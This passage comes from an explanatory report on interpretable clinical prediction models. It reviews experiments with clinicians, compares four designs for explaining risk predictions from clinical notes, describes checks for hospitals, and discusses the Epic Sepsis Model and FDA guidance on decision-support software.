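| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong | Gain over no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% | 5.0 points |
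| List of five | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw these reasons were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). This advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar differences.

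Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors. That fits the comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong answers more than twice as often when GPT-4 gave a list as when it gave reasons. A list of five possibilities may look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. Length does not explain the difference, because both formats were about 200 words long.

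The comparison with a diagnosis alone supports that conclusion less, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in both groups. GPT-4 also gave 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. The extra correct diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, so some of the 7.2-point difference may have come from better advice and not from seeing the reasons.

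To check this, Spitzer and colleagues first kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 77.6% without support. Step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant advantage, but this analysis excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most. They then analyzed all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the results still favored step-by-step reasons.

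The figures for wrong advice are based on few cases, only four of them in the step-by-step group. GPT-4 made a different number of mistakes in each format, so the wrong cases may also have differed in difficulty. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake without the advice is also counted as having followed it.

The experiment is still good evidence that doctors can use written reasons without being misled more often than they would be by an answer alone. The reasons don't have to be faithful for this. If GPT-4 describes a feature of a scan and connects it to a disease, a radiologist can look for the feature and judge the connection, even if something else led GPT-4 to its answer. However, the explanation might not reveal that the model relied on a shortcut.

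### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong explanations. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with a neural network's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with doses set by three specialists.

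| Support | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the first row to the last was significant, but the step from the second to the third was not. Accuracy rose mainly among the four junior clinicians, whereas confidence rose among senior clinicians too. All the clinicians received the forms of support in the same order and saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

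For ten cases, He and colleagues then replaced the explanation with a false one without warning the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their contributions, and had experts check that the result made no medical sense. The false explanations reduced the benefit of the system and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians. He and colleagues report this as a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so it is unclear how much the false explanations worsened the doses themselves.

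In Vienna, random explanations did not noticeably change how much weight physicians gave to advice. One possible reason for the difference is that a clinician choosing an insulin dose can act on a factor such as yesterday's blood glucose, whereas the Vienna physicians were revising a single overall estimate under time pressure. But the studies also measured different things, and ten cases are too few to show whether this explanation is right.

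He and colleagues worked with doctors to add medical rules to the calculation of the genuine explanations, for example to stop them from showing a rise in blood glucose as lowering the dose. Three specialists then rated 74.3% of the items as fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the neural network. If the network had learned a pattern as misleading as the asthma one, the explanations might have hidden it by showing something more plausible.

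### Why the results differ

Clinicians seem to benefit most when they can check an explanation against the patient's data. In Spitzer's study, radiologists could look for a described finding on the scan. Jabbour's study showed clinicians a highlighted region but no statement to check, and the Vienna physicians saw how important each factor supposedly was, which they could not confirm from a patient record. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in the participants' expertise, the model and the time available.

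Clinicians have little time for explanations that take effort to read. The physicians in Vienna spent a median of about three minutes per patient in total, and they knew they were in an experiment. The emergency physicians studied by Iscoe and colleagues spent about one minute on the record. Reading a 200-word explanation would take most of that minute.

In experiments on diagnosis, researchers can count mistakes because each diagnosis is right or wrong. Risk estimates have to be judged over many patients, since a predicted risk of 40% is not wrong if the patient stays well. That may be one reason why studies of risk models so often measure trust, or how much weight clinicians give the model's advice, rather than accuracy. A better design would compare clinicians' estimates with outcomes, using the same measures of ranking and calibration that developers apply to models.

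### How little of this concerns interpretable models of text

None of these experiments compares an inherently interpretable model of clinical notes with a black box. ALFABETO's interpretable model used structured data, and the step-by-step reasons in Spitzer's study came from a black box. Among earlier studies with clinicians that compared types of explanation, Brown and colleagues name only one whose model was trained on clinical notes. That study, by Hou and Wang, examined clinicians' perceptions and preferences. The Cerebra experiment involved clinical notes but did not test the evidence separately from the predicted risk.

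Text-based designs might do better than highlighted X-rays because a clinician can check a copied sentence or the answer to "Is the ejection fraction low?" against the record. The contribution shown beside it is harder to judge, since a clinician can confirm from the notes that the invented patient's ejection fraction is low, but not whether it should add 1.0 or 0.5 to the log-odds.

A direct test would show some clinicians only the predicted risk and others the risk with its evidence, for the same patients. The cases would need to include wrong predictions, misread notes and invented snippets, since the display is supposed to help clinicians catch these errors. The test should also record whether clinicians open the original note to check.

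## The designs compared on one patient, and how to check each

The table shows what each design would display for the invented patient, with one check for the clinician at the bedside and one for the hospital team that tests the model beforehand. A clinician can check a displayed reason most directly by opening the original note, but design A displays no reasons. The four risks come from separately invented numbers, so the differences between them don't show which design is more accurate.

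| | A. Direct prediction | B. Relevance weights | C. Inferred features | D. Scored snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 38% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| What the clinician sees | Only the risk | Clear film 0.5, low ejection fraction 0.3, fast atrial fibrillation 0.2 | Low ejection fraction +1.35, fast atrial fibrillation +0.475, clear lungs −0.56 | Low ejection fraction +1.0, fast atrial fibrillation +0.4, clear lungs −0.4 |
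| Do these numbers produce the risk? | No reasons shown; any explanation comes from a separate procedure | Partly: the model multiplies each weight by a value that the display leaves out | Yes, with the constant | Yes, with the base rate, if the display divides each score by the number of snippets |
| What stays hidden | Everything between the notes and the risk | Whether a sentence raised or lowered the risk | How the language model reached each answer, and any finding without a question | Why a snippet has its score, and evidence the system did not retrieve |
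| Bedside check | Delete a key passage and rerun | Read the top sentences in context, then rerun without one | Compare each answer with the note, correct mistakes and recalculate | Open the notes behind the top snippets, then search for evidence against the condition |
| Check beforehand | Remove headings and templates and rerun; test on each ward | Calculate signed contributions; retrain with equal weights | Compare answers with a clinician's reading; review every coefficient | Count invented snippets and missed evidence; rescore snippets in different words |

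The bedside check for design A requires software that lets a clinician edit a copy of the notes. Without it, the clinician can only compare 38% with their own estimate. A large difference shows that one estimate is wrong, but not which.

### Three faults in four designs

The next table shows where a clinician or reviewer could notice each of three faults just by reading what the model displays.

| Fault | A | B | C | D |
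|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes "rule out sepsis" for a history of sepsis | Nowhere | Nowhere | A wrong answer | A false snippet |
| A note template marks the sicker wards | Nowhere | Possibly a highlighted heading | Nowhere | Possibly some copied wording |
| Good treatment makes a low ejection fraction look protective | Nowhere | Nowhere | A negative coefficient | A negative score |

Doctors write "rule out sepsis", or "R/O sepsis", when they think a patient might have sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection) and want to exclude it. In the study by McInerney and colleagues, Flan-T5 turned this phrase into a statement that the patient had a history of sepsis. The snippet's wording doesn't suggest a mistake, but a clinician can check the snippet against the note. The same is true in design C if the question "Does the patient have a history of sepsis?" gets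 a high answer.

Designs A and B could make the same mistake inside the network. Design B would display the original words, and a clinician who understood them would probably assume the model had processed them correctly. A hospital team can test for the mistake by changing the phrase in a copy of the note, first to "history of sepsis" and then to "sepsis excluded". If the first change makes no difference to the predicted risk and the second lowers it sharply, the network probably treats a suspicion as an established diagnosis.

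Tests of accuracy may miss a consistent misreading. If the language model misreads a phrase the same way throughout the training data, the risk model learns how often patients with that phrase develop the condition, so its predictions can be well calibrated even though the displayed reason is false. The false reason will still mislead a clinician who acts on it, and the predictions may get worse if the hospital switches to a language model that reads the phrase correctly.

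Design B might give a large weight to the heading of a cardiac unit's note template, which would look odd at the top of a list of evidence. Design C has no question about the template, but the language model might give answers closer to "yes" for notes that use it. A clinician who saw 0.9 instead of 0.7 for a low ejection fraction would have no reason to suspect the template. In design D, a snippet may leave out the heading but keep wording typical of the template, and the score may depend on that wording.

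A model can perform fairly well by recognizing the template alone. Suppose two wards are the same size, and 30% of patients in one and 10% in the other develop pulmonary edema. A model that uses no patient information except the ward predicts that ward's rate for everyone in it. This model is perfectly calibrated in both wards and has an overall AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC within each ward is only 0.5. A team should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each ward, whatever the design.

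**A treatment effect.** Suppose doctors promptly give diuretics to every patient with a low ejection fraction, and these patients then develop edema less often than others. A model trained on these doctors' records will predict a lower risk of edema for patients with a low ejection fraction, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. The model can pass calibration tests on every ward and in the following year, but it becomes dangerous if doctors withhold diuretics because of its predictions.

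In design C, the team can find this fault before anyone uses the model on a patient, because the same negative coefficient applies to everyone. Design D has no such coefficient, but a team can average the scores of all the snippets each query retrieved. McInerney and colleagues used 24 queries, which would give 24 averages for edema, few enough for a cardiologist to review in one sitting.

In design A, a reviewer would have to delete the sentence about the ejection fraction and notice that the predicted risk rises. In design B, the effect of deleting a sentence also depends on the other sentences, so the sentence's signed contribution is a better guide. In every design, the reviewer needs to know how the hospital treats the condition, because overlapping inputs or documentation habits can also produce an unexpected sign.

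### Checking one patient

To check a feature or snippet against its source, a clinician can take these steps:

1. Open the passage it came from. For an inferred feature, the software should link to the chunk of text that gave the highest answer.
2. Read the surrounding sentences. The finding may be suspected, ruled out or long resolved, or it may concern a relative.
3. Check the date, and whether someone copied the text from an older note.
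4. If the feature or snippet is wrong, correct or remove it and recalculate the risk.

Opening the note is a more reliable check than memory. The annotators in the study by McInerney and colleagues remembered seeing four of the five wholly or partly invented snippets when they first reviewed the records. The paper suggests that some of these statements had been true of the patient at some point but were not supported by the notes they were generated from. One snippet reported a breast mass that appeared in the header of a report but not in its body, so a clinician who read only the top of the note would have accepted it.

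Checking the source shows whether a statement is true, but not whether it affected the prediction. Deleting it and rerunning the model tests that:

1. Remove the passage, and any copies of it, from a duplicate of the record.
2. Rerun the whole system, including the language model that extracts features or snippets.
3. Compare the old and new risks on the log-odds scale.
4. Repeat the test with an irrelevant passage of similar length.

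The last step matters most for designs B and D, where averaging can change the predicted risk even if the deleted passage was neutral. If the predicted risk does not change, another passage may contain the same information.

Neither procedure finds evidence that the system missed. To find it, a clinician has to decide before looking at the display what evidence would change the decision, then search the record for it. For the invented patient, this would mean finding the latest chest film and the latest ejection fraction measurement. The search takes only a minute or two if the record software works well, but an emergency physician may have no more time than that for the whole record. A hospital therefore cannot leave all the checking to clinicians at the bedside.

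### Checking the model before anyone uses it

For design C, the main preparation is to compare the inferred features with a clinician's reading of, say, 50 records. The clinician should answer the questions without seeing the language model's answers, to avoid automation bias. The team should count errors separately for each question, because an average can hide a question that the language model usually gets wrong.

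Finding no errors in 50 records is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 records, p is 5.8%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of records, which gives 6%. One error in the 50 records raises the limit to about 9%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 records without an error.

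The limit is much higher for uncommon findings. If one patient in ten has a low ejection fraction, a random sample of 50 records will include only about five. Even if the language model finds all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of cases. The team should therefore add records in which a reliable source, such as a heart ultrasound report, shows the finding. It should also check a sample of the model's "yes" answers for false findings.

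For design D, the team also needs to measure what the system fails to retrieve. A clinician reads complete records, without seeing the snippets, and marks every passage that counts for or against the condition. The team then looks for a snippet that matches each passage and records where any missing evidence was lost:

- The language model answered "no" to the first prompt, so it was never asked for evidence. Different wording or a better model may help.
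- The note contained several relevant findings for one query, but the system can take only one. Splitting long notes may help.
- The system retrieved the finding but ranked it too low to appear on the screen. In this case it still affected the predicted risk.
- No query covered the finding, which is especially likely for evidence against a condition.

The sample should include patients who did not develop the condition, because their records contain more reassuring evidence. It should also include very long records. McInerney and colleagues excluded patients with more than 200 reports to save computation, but many emergency patients now have more notes than that, and results from shorter records may not apply to them.

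The remaining tests need only predictions, outcomes and their timing, so they work for all four designs. The team runs the model on patients from a period after the training data ended, without showing the results to staff. It groups these patients by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who developed the condition. It repeats this comparison and calculates the AUROC for each ward and for groups defined by age, sex, race and major illnesses. Small groups need a longer test period because a handful of outcomes is too few to show whether a model is calibrated.

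Published studies often omit these tests. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Of these, 17 tested a model in another region or institution and 16 reported an explanation method, but only 12 assessed calibration. Only 46 clearly predicted a future outcome, while most of the others identified existing disease. The review used a single database and covers one disease, but a hospital that buys a model should not assume that someone has already run these tests.

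### The Epic Sepsis Model: a readable form without access

Doctors can review a model's coefficients only if the developer discloses them. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health record software, did not do so for the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about hospital patients who may be developing sepsis. That version was a penalized logistic regression, a logistic regression fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. It used structured data, so it had no hidden language model like the one in design C. With the list of inputs and coefficients, a doctor could have seen exactly how each input changed the predicted risk.

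Hospitals received much less than that. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which has a co-author from Epic, names the type of model and the broad kinds of input: demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. It says the training data came from three health systems but gives no coefficients. Epic's information sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

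Documentation can omit more than coefficients. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, combined 15 reporting guidelines into a list of 220 items and checked the documentation of 12 models from one vendor against it. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the requested items. The documentation often lacked information on fairness and on reliability, including tests at other institutions.

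In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's model on almost 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those alerts were followed by sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but it would also miss more patients with sepsis and leave the AUROC unchanged.

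Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap mainly to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong for that definition, but that the definition was not the one that matters to patients. A model trained on this definition predicts when clinicians will recognize sepsis, and it may miss the patients they overlook.

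The inputs included antibiotics, which added to the problem. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so this is a form of leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured its effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by changing which predictions counted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the highest score in each stay up to a given moment.

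| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition. Before any such order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Part of the decline may come from having less data early in a stay, but the last row is still the relevant result for a clinician who wants a warning before noticing sepsis. Bennett and colleagues had found that the model typically reached the alert threshold seven hours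 after the first lactate test in the Colorado data, which suggested the same problem.

If antibiotics had a large positive coefficient, a doctor reading the full list might have asked who orders the drugs and when, much as the team predicting head injuries became suspicious of "brain bleed". Instead, researchers found the fault using scores, outcomes and timestamps. They could have done the same with a neural network, so the model's readability didn't help them.

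The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83 in external tests of the model's first version.

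Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to read than a logistic regression, and it predicts better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90.

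This does not show that trees predict sepsis better than logistic regression, because Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, and each health system adjusted the new version to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues could not test the new version without that adjustment.

Local testing is still necessary. The score threshold that identified 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could produce far too many alerts or far too few. Even at these thresholds, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original version.

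US rules require developers of certified health record software to provide detailed information about the predictive tools they supply with it, in what regulators call a "model card" (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026). ASTP/ONC, the federal office that oversees health information technology, has proposed removing this requirement to reduce developers' costs (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Hospitals would then have to get the information through their contracts or do without it.

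### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, 2026:

1. The software does not analyze medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing.
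2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A model that processes the written report of a chest film can meet the first condition, because the FDA treats a radiology report as medical information, not as an image. The last condition is the most relevant to interpretability. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the data and methods behind the algorithm, and the clinical validation results. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data.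 These recommendations apply to software "whether or not it is proprietary", so trade secrecy does not excuse a developer from explaining the basis for a recommendation.

The guidance allows recommendations based on machine learning if the clinician gets enough information to assess them. It does not require an inherently interpretable model or published coefficients. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer reports training it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The program fails the review condition because clinicians cannot learn which information it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent and representative, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

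Design A would probably fail for the same reason if it displayed only a percentage. Designs C and D can list the variables and their contributions, while design B can show the passages but not whether each one raises or lowers the predicted risk. A developer might add a post-hoc explanation to design A and present the inputs it ranks highest as the key variables. The guidance mentions usability testing but no test of faithfulness, so it does little to prevent a convincing but wrong list.

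The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the review condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. It also says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Software that detects sepsis and alerts staff is therefore a device, even if it displays every coefficient.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for this program if it meets the other conditions. A program that uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight. The same would probably apply to a model that warned intensive care staff about the invented patient's pulmonary edema. Hospitals can still use software that the FDA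 regulates as a device, but its developer has to meet the device requirements.
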